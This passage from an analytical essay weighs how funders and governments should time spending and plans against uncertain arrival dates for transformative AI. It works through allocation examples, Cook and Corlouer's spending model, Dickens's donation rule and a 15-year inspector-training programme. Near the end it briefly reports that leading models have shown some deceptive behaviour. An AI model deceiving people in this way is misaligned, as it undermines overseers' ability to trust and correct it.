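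But her work matters more in some years than in others, and it can still matter after the deadline. People have probably made some important decisions about AI already, and they will make more before it arrives, during the transition and afterwards. The post therefore replaces the arrival date with a distribution of *decision importance*, the share of important decisions that fall in each period. Its shares come from a conversation with Greenblatt.

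| Period | Share of decision importance | Assumed leverage | Share × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 |

On importance alone, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20, or 60, up to the end of 2036. The degree scores nothing in the first period and 1.4 × 45, or 63, afterwards, so it comes out slightly ahead. Adjusting for leverage raises the job's score to 90 and leaves the degree's at 63. The post compares taking the job to arriving at a fire immediately with a less powerful hose.

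The result changes only because of the leverage of 3 for the years before 2029. The options tie at a leverage of 1.2, so even a slight advantage for early work favours the job. At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth the delay. According to the post, its multipliers may be completely wrong. They come from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question.

Greenblatt's arguments for higher leverage are also about worlds in which AI arrives early, but the table applies the multiplier to everything decided before 2029. Some of those decisions, such as a law passed in 2028, might matter most if AI arrives in 2035. Using a multiplier of 3 for all of them probably overstates the case for the job.

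The result also applies only to this choice. The degree would still help her if AI turned out to be further away, whatever form it took. Research aimed at AI in 2040 is a riskier investment. It loses value because more people will be working on the problem by then, and because the researcher may have guessed wrong about the technology.

### Hedging, betting and dividing up the work

*Hedging* against early arrival means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. *Betting* on early arrival means making plans that make sense only if it happens. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may have started betting, but he isn't sure because nobody can see the whole range of their work.

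Suppose a community of 100 people thinks early arrival is 20% likely and twice as important to prepare for as late arrival. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the best split is in proportion to probability times importance, which is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late. About 33 people would then prepare for early arrival, 13 more than the probability alone would suggest.

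Now suppose that another 100 people will join in time to prepare for late arrival but too late to help with early arrival. Two-thirds of the eventual 200, or 133 people, should still work on late arrival. The newcomers provide 100 of them, so only 33 of the original members need to do it, and the other 67 should work on early arrival. An outsider who counted only the current members would think the community was betting on early arrival, although it would be dividing the work sensibly over time.

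The example assumes that newcomers can do late work as well as today's members could, which is often false for slow projects. Someone who joins in 2035 can't start a research field that needed to begin in 2027, and as Forethought points out, some of the work that would help with late arrival loses value if it is delayed. So a community can safely leave late work to newcomers if they can do it quickly, but it has to start the slow projects itself.

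One person doesn't have to divide her time in the same proportions as the community. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very early arrival, and school pupils on later arrival, because their leverage differs even if they all agree about the probabilities.

Suppose Priya works at an AI company, which makes her twice as effective on the quick project as in the funder's example. Tom is still at school and is a third as effective on it as in that example. They are equally good at the slow project, and both use the funder's probabilities.

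| | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2.35 | 1.425 |
| Tom | 0.39 | 1.425 |

If Priya takes the quick project and Tom the slow one, their total is about 3.8, compared with about 2.8 if each splits their time evenly between the two. Neither has to believe that AI will arrive on any particular date, so we can't infer people's forecasts from their jobs.

The best choice of project also depends on what other people are working on. If 90 of the 100 people in a community already work on early arrival, and the ideal number is 67, the next person should probably work on late arrival, even if she thinks early arrival deserves most of the effort. It helps her more to ask where one more person would do the most good than to ask how she would assign everyone if she could. This is hard in practice because nobody seems to have counted how much work goes to each timeline. Ord thinks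 the people working on AI risk do too little that takes five years or more to pay off, whereas *Timelines to what?* leaves open whether the field's present split is far wrong.

### Why regret is a poor guide

People often choose projects by imagining how they would feel if they were wrong. Ord says there is a 1 in 5 chance that he would be "kicking" himself for writing a book that came out too late. But writing it would still be the right choice if it were his best option after discounting its value for that chance.

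Regret can be defined as the difference between what a person achieved and what the best choice would have achieved in hindsight. In the funder's example, the slow project has a regret of 3 if AI arrives within five years and none otherwise. The chance of arrival within five years is 20%, so the expected regret is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The quick project has a regret of 0.5 in the middle period and 1.5 in the last, so its expected regret is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1.5, or 0.85. The slow project is better by 0.25, which is also the difference between the two totals of 1.425 and 1.175. The two differences always match because both projects are compared with the same best choices. Calculating expected regret correctly therefore gives the same answer as the original rule, with more work.

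When people anticipate regret, they rarely calculate it this way. Someone who dreads the worst case will choose the quick project to avoid a regret of 3, the largest in the example, however unlikely it is. People who dislike being wrong will choose whatever pays off in the most likely period, even if the stakes are low then.

Cotton-Barratt thought this second tendency discouraged people from working on early arrival. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will probably look foolish. In hindsight, people will think the chance was much lower than 1%, perhaps zero, although 1% may have been a reasonable estimate at the time. Now that many people expect AI within a few years, people in some circles might feel more foolish for having started a doctorate than for having prepared for early arrival.

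However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord both worry that if people warn loudly about early arrival and look foolish when nothing happens, the public may stop listening before AI does arrive. The calculation should include this damage by lowering a project's leverage in the later periods. In the funder's example, if publicity for the quick project reduced its leverage in the last period by 0.5, its total would fall from 1.175 to 0.95.

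## How fast to spend money meant for preparation

A funder who has chosen her projects still has to decide how much to spend each year. Savings earn a return, so waiting would let her pay for more work later. But work can only help people prepare for transformative AI if it is done before the AI arrives.

Suppose she could delay a $1 million grant for five years while the money grows by 8.5% a year, to about $1.5 million. The decade-scale adviser gives a 21% chance that AI arrives first, so the expected value of waiting is 79% of $1.5 million, or about $1.19 million. The near-term adviser gives a 50% chance, which lowers the expected value to about $0.75 million. She should wait if she believes the first adviser and spend now if she believes the second.

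This sum leaves out two things. Doubling a budget doesn't double the useful work, and some kinds of work get more expensive with time.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include both. They treat all the money meant for reducing AI risk as one fund. Each year the fund spends some of it on research, some on influence over the people who develop AI, and saves the rest. With Cook's own estimates filled in, and money in millions of dollars, the yearly changes are:

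Change in money = rM − x − y

Change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Change in influence = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

*M*, *R* and *I* are the stocks of money, research and influence, *r* is the rate at which money grows, and *x* and *y* are the year's spending on research and influence.

Research output rises with yearly spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more research. Spreading the same sum over two years instead of one produces 62% more research, so leaving all the spending until the end is very wasteful. Research also goes out of date at about 3% a year.

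Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, which is why *I* appears in the first term. The factor *c* is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall towards 0.02 as more groups competed for AI developers' attention.

Research and influence together give *preparedness*, S:

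S = (γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Here γ is the weight given to research, between 0 and 1. Plenty of research can partly make up for a lack of influence, and the reverse. Preparedness then determines Q, the chance that things go well if AGI arrives:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is the S-shaped logistic curve, on which extra work helps most when success is about 50% likely. S₀ is the preparedness at that point, and *l* is the curve's steepness.

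The fund's aim is to make U as large as possible:

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

U is the sum, over all future dates, of the chance of success at each date weighted by p(t), the probability density of arrival at that date. The last factor reduces each date's contribution by about 2% for each year of delay, to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U, though it may miss the best one.

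The published equations contain two slips. The formula for Q is missing its fraction, so it would give probabilities above 1, and a sign error makes influence grow by itself instead of fading. The surrounding text makes the intended versions clear.

### How fast the fund should spend

The table gives the model's best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets are the gain in U over spending a constant 4%, half on research and half on influence. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

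| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. The pace of spending hardly matters in the bottom right-hand corner, because success is unlikely whatever the fund does.

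Cook assumed that the money was growing by 20% a year and that this rate would fall only gradually to 8.5%, so at first the fund could spend 12% a year and still grow.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives inconsistent values for several figures. For the hard case with a 2050 median, the text gives 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places, and for the hard case with a 2040 median it gives both 8% and 6%. The gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median is 15% in the results table but "around 30%" in the discussion. The overall gain over spending at the time is 15% to 50% in the summary and 18% to 40% later on. The LessWrong edition gives this overall gain as 5% to 40%, which fits the table best.

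A later addition to the paper matters more than these discrepancies. Cook replaced his single estimates with ranges for nearly every input and looked for a schedule that did well across them. The best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before then and 6% after. Cook warned that he had run few simulations. Even so, a funder who is unsure of the inputs has little reason to copy the 25% to 35% in the first column, which is meant for a funder who knows AGI will probably arrive early.

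### What a late warning is worth

The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also tried a "fire alarm", a point at which funders learn exactly when AGI will arrive. If they could then spend 10% of their money over six months, U rose by 36%. If they could spend 20% over a year, U rose by 56%, more than the fund could gain from better timing in any cell of the table.

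These sizes are unreliable because the model uses an exponent of 0.05 for research spending after the warning and 0.3 before it. The value of last-minute work relative to earlier work therefore depends on whether money is measured in dollars or millions of dollars, which should make no difference. The paper is also inconsistent about how fast a funder should spend before a warning. In the main results, the prospect of a warning raises the best rate of spending beforehand, perhaps because existing research makes last-minute research more productive. In the later addition, Cook expected the best rate to be higher without a warning.

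It is easier to accept the qualitative point that a warning is useful only if funders recognise it, can turn their investments into cash within months, and already know what they would buy.

### What a better forecast is worth

Cook later used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting her timeline. He compared a short view, with a median of 2027, and a medium view, with a median of 2039. He reports in his summary that a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium view to near certainty in the short one, and changes her spending to match, gains 40%, while the reverse correction gains 20%.

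In Cook's worked example, the larger gain comes from moving from short to medium, which raises U from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. Moving from medium to short raises it from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%. His discussion of the results agrees with the example, so the summary, which says the opposite, probably swaps the two. It makes sense that wrongly expecting early arrival lowers U more in this model, since the fund spends money that would have grown quickly.

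A funder gains almost nothing from a small correction to the probability she gives to transformative AI arriving soon. Moving from 40% to 60% helps her very little, because her old spending schedule was already a compromise between early and late arrival, and the new one is much the same. Changes of less than ten percentage points hardly matter wherever she starts.

The large gains are also unlikely. A funder who gives the short view a 5% chance should expect at most about a 5% chance of becoming nearly certain of it, so a possible 20% gain amounts to an expected gain of about 1%. Research on timelines is most valuable to a funder who suspects she is overconfident, and one who is near even odds would probably do better to look for good grants.

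### Why other models give slower rates

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, faced this problem with his own money. An older model of his gives much lower spending rates than Cook and Corlouer's. If the median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If the median is about 2050, the best rate peaks at around 3%. If the median is a century away, the fund should spend nothing for 50 years.

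The main reason is that the older model assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives, provided the AGI is friendly, so spending on safety leaves less to spend in a much better world. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best rate was far higher, with the fund spending everything at once under some conditions.

Two other assumptions contribute to the difference. In Dickens's older model, money turns into research instantly at any scale, so a late rush wastes nothing. In Cook and Corlouer's model, rushing wastes money and influence gets more expensive every year, both of which favour starting early. Dickens also assumes ordinary market returns, whereas Cook's fund starts with 20% growth, so it can spend more without shrinking.

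In Dickens's 2026 model, which leaves out the value of leftover money, the best plan is to spend about 20% of starting wealth in the first year if the median arrival date is seven years away. Dickens would give away 20% a year if he knew that the singularity, his term for the arrival, was five years off, and 10% a year if it was ten years off. If he thought the two dates equally likely, he would put half his money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five.

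The same rule works for any distribution. The table applies it to the minister's three invented advisers, using the same probability curves as before.

| Forecast | Share of starting wealth to give in the first year |
|---|---|
| Median 5 years | 30% |
| Median 12 years | 14% |
| Median 30 years | 6% |
| Combined | 17% |

A funder who spread her money evenly over the combined median of about 12 years would give about 8% in the first year. This is half of what the rule suggests, because an even split ignores the chance that transformative AI arrives early. Dickens recommends repeating the calculation before each donation, since every year brings new information.

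Dickens's rule ignores investment returns. One reader thought this a serious omission and expected funds that bet on AI to return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens, who assumes about 5% after inflation, replied that shares that have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Returns of 5% a year would barely change his answer, but returns of 50% or more could reverse it.

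### Whether money keeps its value after arrival

In 2026 the same disagreement appeared among people who advise much larger donors. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They thought investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then. They also thought AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill, so donors would not need to spend their money before AGI arrives. MacAskill thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. He also worried that it might fail altogether if giving well depends on slow learning from experience.

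MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give 5% of their current budget by the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from Manifund, a group that helps donors make grants. Manifund thought 30% to 50% would be better. Spread evenly over the period, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is about 9% to 15%.

Manifund's best argument is that other donors' money will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the money in the field. If she waits until her $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the stock held by future donors at AI companies will also have grown, and her money might be 1% of the $1 trillion the field receives that year. If a donor's impact depends on her share of the total, high returns help her only when they are higher than other donors' returns. Cook and Corlouer's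 model can't represent this effect because it has only one fund.

The argument assumes that the other donors will give, and to similar projects. If they don't, a patient donor could be very valuable. A commenter on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* thought the dispute came partly from MacAskill's concern with how good the future will be if humanity survives, which money might influence more once the explosion has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to wait. Cook has since guessed that money will most likely be useless after superintelligence, which favours giving faster.

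A comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* gives an example with invented numbers. The commenter values $1 for a favourite project now as much as $1.70 for similar work in a year. Money without a fixed purpose is more flexible, because a better project may turn up, so $1.40 of it in a year would be worth as much as $1 for the project now. Waiting then makes sense only if investments will return more than 40% over the year.

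A funder who can't decide whether money will keep its value could divide her money between two spending rules, as Dickens divides money between arrival dates. If she applied the 17% rule to half and MacAskill's 1.5% to the other half, she would spend about 9% of the total in the first year.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook's funding figures are out of date. Of the $32 billion he counted in the effective altruism community, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after the paper came out. Without that fortune, Cook's estimate of the growth rate would have been about 7% instead of 21%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but even with 5% growth, that rate was higher than the rate at which funders were then spending.

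The table's dates are also out of date. Its first column assumes a 2030 median, which was eight years away in 2022, so it now suits someone whose median is about 2034. Kokotajlo's median is nearer than any in the table, and Ord's 2038 falls between the first two columns.

The claim that funders should spend more was based on spending rates of at most 3% a year, which no longer describe the largest funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. That would be a quarter of the $4 billion Cook thought was available in 2022, but the fund has changed too much since then for the comparison to show whether the rate is now right. Much of the money still to come is also uncertain. *Coefficient Giving just gave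 GiveWell $1 billion* quotes the foundation as saying that it depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

The conclusion that earlier arrival calls for faster spending depends much less on the 2022 inputs. Dickens's models give the same result under quite different assumptions. Cook and Corlouer thought their model was weakest for late arrival, because it leaves out research that other people will do anyway. By 2050 that could be most of the research, so the rates in the last column deserve the least trust.

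None of these models limits how much a funder can spend well in a year, apart from the diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's. That limit now seems to matter a lot. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A reader objected that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each. The author answered that some might not meet the foundation's standard and that others were waiting for someone to assess them. Finding founders for new organisations takes even longer.

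A funder in this position may have a best rate of 17% but be able to spend only 5% well. Her first grants should then go to raising that limit, for example by hiring grantmakers or helping good organisations expand. Coefficient Giving gives this as a reason to hurry even if more money is coming, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it. Computing power may be quicker to acquire than staff. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes grants of that size for safety research done by AI. This would let a few people spend a lot, provided they can judge whether the research is good.

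## Planning for late arrival and planning as if it never comes

A funder who expects transformative AI in the 2040s has good reason to spend slowly. In any one year, her budget may look much like the budget of a funder who thinks transformative AI will never arrive. Both might pay for a few doctorates and a survey of how companies use AI, and neither would rush to write emergency procedures.

A plan for late arrival has three things that a plan for non-arrival lacks. It includes some work that is worth doing only because transformative AI may come. It sets a latest starting date for that work, counted back from when people would need the results. It also sets a condition for changing course, such as a forecast at which people should switch from the slow work to something quicker.

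To tell whether an office is planning for transformative AI to arrive late or never, someone could ask its head what she would cut from the plan if she knew it would never arrive. If she would cut nothing, the office is planning as if it never comes, even if the plan mentions 2045 on its first page. Few people choose to plan this way, but they end up doing so because they expect AI to arrive late, see nothing urgent to do, and leave it out.

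Planners can sometimes reasonably leave transformative AI out of a plan. A city that is resurfacing roads next summer can ignore AI in the 2040s. The old argument for ignoring it in a wider range of plans assumed that it was at least 30 years away, and as Toner observed, many established sceptics no longer believe that.

### A programme that takes 15 years

Suppose a minister is considering a programme to train inspectors who could check whether countries were keeping an agreement on AI. The programme would take 15 years, because people have to design the courses, teach the first students and give them a decade of experience. It would cost 1 unit. Its value would be 10 units if it were ready by the time transformative AI arrived, and zero otherwise. Her adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI never arrives. If it does arrive, he expects the time until then to follow a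 lognormal distribution with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.08. All these numbers are invented.

If she starts now, the programme will be ready in year 15. If AI arrives at all, the chance that it arrives before then is Φ(ln(15/20) / 1.08), or 39.5%, and the chance that it arrives later is 60.5%. Multiplying 60.5% by 0.8, because there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives, gives a 48% chance that the inspectors are ready in time, so the expected benefit is about 4.8. If she starts in ten years, they will be ready in year 25, and the same calculation gives an expected benefit of about 3.3.

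| | AI arrives too early | AI arrives once the programme is ready | AI never arrives | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 32% | 48% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Start in ten years | 47% | 33% | 20% | 3.3 |

The whole loss comes from the 15% chance that AI arrives between year 15 and year 25. Waiting saves a little money, because there is a 21% chance that AI arrives in the first ten years, in which case she never pays for the programme. After subtracting the expected cost, starting now is worth 3.8 and waiting is worth about 2.6.

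A minister who assumes transformative AI will never arrive would expect no benefit from the programme whenever it starts. She would consider it a waste of money and see no harm in postponing it. She is also unlikely to discover her mistake before AI arrives, because nobody will notice the lack of inspectors until then.

With these numbers, the benefit of starting now falls below the cost only if the probability that transformative AI never arrives is above about 83%. A minister who puts that probability at 80% should still start the programme unless she has a better use for the money.

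The latest starting date depends on how much risk she will accept. If she wants at least a 40% chance that the inspectors are ready when AI arrives, she has to start by year 5. The programme would then be ready in year 20, which is the adviser's median, and half of 80% is 40%. Counting from the end of 2026, her deadline is the end of 2031.

To see when the minister might change course, suppose a shorter programme takes five years and is worth 4. With a median of 20 years, its expected benefit is 2.9, compared with 4.8 for the long one. If the adviser's median fell to 5 years, the short programme's expected benefit would be 1.6 and the long one's about 1.2. The two are equal at a median of about seven years, so the minister could write into the plan that she will switch if the adviser's median falls below that. A *trigger* is an observation, named in advance, that sets off a specified change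 of plan.

The best reason to wait is that she would know more in ten years and could design a better programme. To make up for the delay, the later programme would have to be worth nearly 14 at arrival instead of 10. It could be, since AI may look quite different by then, but she could get much of the improvement by starting now and revising the courses as she learns.

### The world that late AI would arrive in

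The programme is worth 10 only if it still suits the world when AI arrives. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the same companies would be using much the same technology. If AI arrived that soon, Ord would bet that it happened roughly as in *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly setting off recursive self-improvement.

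By 2035 the US will have held two more presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032. AI may work differently. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer, the design they rely on. Today's leading AI companies may be gone, perhaps because a financial bubble burst and ruined those that had borrowed and built the most. China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

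A policy's effects can also change over time. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which may keep China behind for a few years. But the restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so. Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. A policy that looks good to someone expecting transformative AI in 2028 could therefore leave the United States worse off if it arrives in 2035.

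Public opinion may change as much as technology. If AI has pushed unemployment above 10%, voters may demand rules that no politician would propose now. Ord therefore recommends being more open to approaches that wouldn't work today, and less enthusiastic about those that depend on particular companies or officials. He also thinks people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

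The expected benefit of the minister's programme is about 4.8 times its cost, so the programme is worth starting if it keeps more than about a fifth of its value. Suppose she trains the inspectors to examine one company's present models. If that knowledge is worth 2 at arrival instead of 10, the expected benefit falls to just below the programme's cost. The training is more likely to keep its value if it teaches them how to inspect an unfamiliar system and how to tell when someone is hiding something.

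Late arrival also makes slow projects more valuable, even after discounting them for the chance that AI comes before they are finished. Ord's list of these projects includes founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate, training students and rising to a senior job in government. He thinks quicker work would usually do more good than any of these over the next three years, but some of them can do far more over 10 or 15 years.

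Treaties can be slow for a different reason. Countries won't limit their AI unless they can check that others are doing the same, and people have had little time to work out how to do that. Ord points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to prove that it had destroyed some of its bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. The idea is simple, but he thinks people reach such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time. Similarly, he says it would be pointless to start an international alternative to a single country's AI programme if AI were two years away, but it might be the most important project of all if AI were ten years away.

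All of this work needs support for many years, so Ord advises the people doing it to avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI comes late.

That advice could go too far. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years shouldn't keep quiet to protect her reputation, because officials need to know. She can give her 1 in 5 estimate, say that it probably won't have arrived by then, and explain what she would recommend in that case. If it hasn't arrived after five years, she can show that she said this was the likely outcome.

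### What each plan would include

The table gives examples of what a government might do under each assumption.

| | Soon | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Make current models safer and easier to monitor | Found research fields and look for safety methods that don't depend on today's designs | Improve AI products and study the harm they do now |
| Education and careers | Move experienced people into urgent jobs | Fund doctorates, train teachers and help people rise to senior posts | Teach workers to use AI tools |
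| Public institutions | Write emergency procedures for existing agencies | Build an agency that can retrain its staff and change its remit as AI changes | Add AI to the work of existing regulators |
| International agreements | Set up a hotline between the countries now leading in AI | Develop ways to verify a treaty, and train inspectors | Agree on product standards and trade rules |

Planning for late arrival and planning for non-arrival are hard to tell apart in the first year because slow work starts small. A new research field may begin with one professor and two students, and a treaty may begin with a report on how to count chips. A government planning for non-arrival could fund either for ordinary reasons. The difference becomes clear when the work has to grow. In year four, a government planning for late arrival funds ten more students, while one planning for non-arrival asks how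 the first two have helped industry.

A government can combine work from several columns. If it gives early arrival a 20% chance, it should do some of the work in the first column as well as the second. Much of the work in the third is worth doing in any case, because people will keep using ordinary AI products until transformative AI arrives, and perhaps afterwards.

### Whether AI as normal technology means planning for never

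Narayanan and Kapoor claim that planning past their horizon is futile. Whether they also recommend planning as if nothing beyond that horizon will ever come depends on the event in question.

If the event is AI that changes the economy as much as electricity did, they are planning for late arrival. They think it will come but take decades, and they want governments to invest in training, public data and electricity grids so that people benefit from it. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that policymakers should take AI seriously. He also said it was valid to worry about the threats that others fear, including threats to humanity's existence, and that he was glad people were researching them.

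The answer is less clear for AI that could take over from humanity. In their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero. Yet they ask governments to do two things that would help if they were wrong.

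One is to reduce uncertainty. They want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and to fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, about which they say remarkably little is known. The other is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Examples include hiring more technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. They call most of these measures "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops.

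An official who knew superintelligence would never come would still keep a no-regret policy, so by the test of what she would cut, this looks like planning for non-arrival. But the test is a little unfair here, because an early-warning system that is useful against ordinary accidents would also help people notice something worse. The essay also advises policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently, and Narayanan says in his keynote for AI as Normal Technology that the framework holds only until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

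Narayanan and Kapoor give a condition for changing course but don't say what the new course would be. They propose little work whose value depends on superintelligence arriving, and they set no date by which any of it must start. Their plan for superintelligence is to decide later, with better information and a stronger government. That differs from planning as if it will never arrive, as long as someone returns to the question and governments build resilience.

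Governments have so far done little to build resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A year earlier, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank had described society's preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track".

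In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids now, and for screening orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. They warn that if governments rely on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could cause instability, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had already invested in resilience. This is good reasoning about a danger whose date is unknown, and it is hard to see why it should apply to cyberattacks but not to anything beyond their horizon.

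### Alexander's objection to waiting

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project object to putting off work on a risk just because it isn't immediate. They think transformative AI will probably arrive in less than 25 years, but for the sake of argument they accept that it may take 50, 100 or even 200, and ask what people should do about a crisis that far away.

Alexander and his colleagues answer that many people already wish earlier governments had built more nuclear power, borrowed less, allowed more housing in big cities and stopped doctors from overprescribing antibiotics. In each case, acting earlier would have been easier than dealing with the result. They accept that distant risks deserve less effort, because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but argue that some basic precautions are still worthwhile. If AI takes as long as their opponents expect, it will be a problem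 for today's children, who would have reason to resent their parents for wasting the time.

The best reply is that the four examples are unusually favourable to early action. When governments borrowed too much or built too little, people could already say what the problem was and what would reduce it. The problem beyond Narayanan and Kapoor's horizon may be nothing like what anyone now imagines. Someone in 1780 who worried about the safety of computers could not have done anything useful, and might have done harm by persuading Parliament to restrict the wrong machines. Improving schools and scientific societies would have been better, because it would have helped people deal with whatever came. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that this is what they mean by resilience.

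This is a strong argument against writing detailed rules for the AI of 2070. It is a weaker argument against slow, general preparation, such as training inspectors or founding a research field, because that can adapt as people learn more. Unlike with computers in 1780, researchers can already study early versions of some of AI's dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself acknowledges that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, though it treats this as an engineering problem.

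The two sides also disagree about how much warning people will get. Waiting until the future is clearer works only if the warning is longer than the lead time. Suppose the advanced but normal AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe exists by 2050, and people can then see that the next stage will arrive in 2060. If the minister waits until 2050 to start her 15-year programme, the inspectors will be ready in 2065, five years too late. If the warning is 50 years instead of ten, they will be ready 35 years early.

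Narayanan and Kapoor compare today with the start of the Industrial Revolution, long before electricity. This suggests a long warning, as does their rejection of sudden jumps in AI's abilities. But they don't estimate how long the warning would be, so a minister can't tell which slow projects are safe to postpone. She could accept almost everything they say about the pace of change and still start the projects with the longest lead times now. If those projects start small, she loses little by being wrong, and Alexander's side asks for little more than this. He and his colleagues say that many of their recommendations match Narayanan and Kapoor's, and call them "maybe 75% allies".

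### How planning for late arrival turns into planning for never

A minister who sets out to plan for the late arrival of transformative AI may end up planning as if it will never arrive, because each step in that direction looks sensible.

**Budget cycles.** A budget committee usually decides whether to start something this year or next. In the example, postponing the programme by a year lowers its expected benefit from 4.84 to 4.65, a loss of less than 4%, so almost any urgent project would seem a better use of this year's money. But the committee faces the same choice every year, and ten postponements lower the expected benefit by 31%. The programme will still look attractive throughout. If AI hasn't arrived after ten years, starting then has an expected benefit of about 4.2 for a cost of 1, so the committee may think it has lost very little.

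People can spot this by comparing successive versions of the plan. If the starting date moves back a year each time while the forecast stays the same, the committee is postponing the work without a reason. Another sign is that work on AI's long-term effects gets only the money left over at the end of the year. Setting a deadline for starting the work helps, especially if anyone who wants to move it has to explain in writing what has changed.

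If 2027 and 2028 pass without transformative AI, some people will dismiss every forecast of it, including the one by the minister's adviser, who never expected it so soon. By his numbers, five years without transformative AI should raise the chance of non-arrival from 20% to about 22%, and ten years to about 25%. Both figures are far below the 83% at which the programme stops being worthwhile.

The clearest sign of this error is someone cancelling work meant for the 2040s because a forecast for 2028 was wrong. A less obvious sign is people no longer giving a probability and starting to describe transformative AI as something that others used to believe in. The minister can protect the plan by recording now how far an uneventful year should move her estimate and what would justify a bigger change, such as several years in which AI's abilities hardly improved despite heavy spending.

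Officials may hear that experts disagree and conclude that they can carry on as usual. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should handle AI, notes that uncertainty about AI's future makes delay tempting, but that delay has its own risks. Ord argues that by the time experts agree, it will be too late for anything but crude, hurried measures. Officials who wait for agreement are therefore choosing those measures, even though they won't see it as a choice.

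A government can put off a decision without making this mistake. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that governments should focus on keeping their options open. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what that AI could do. The minister's adviser could accept both assumptions, since he gives arrival within ten years a 21% chance. But keeping options open takes work. A government that wants to be able to inspect data centres in 2040 needs people who know how, and it may need legal powers that take years to pass.

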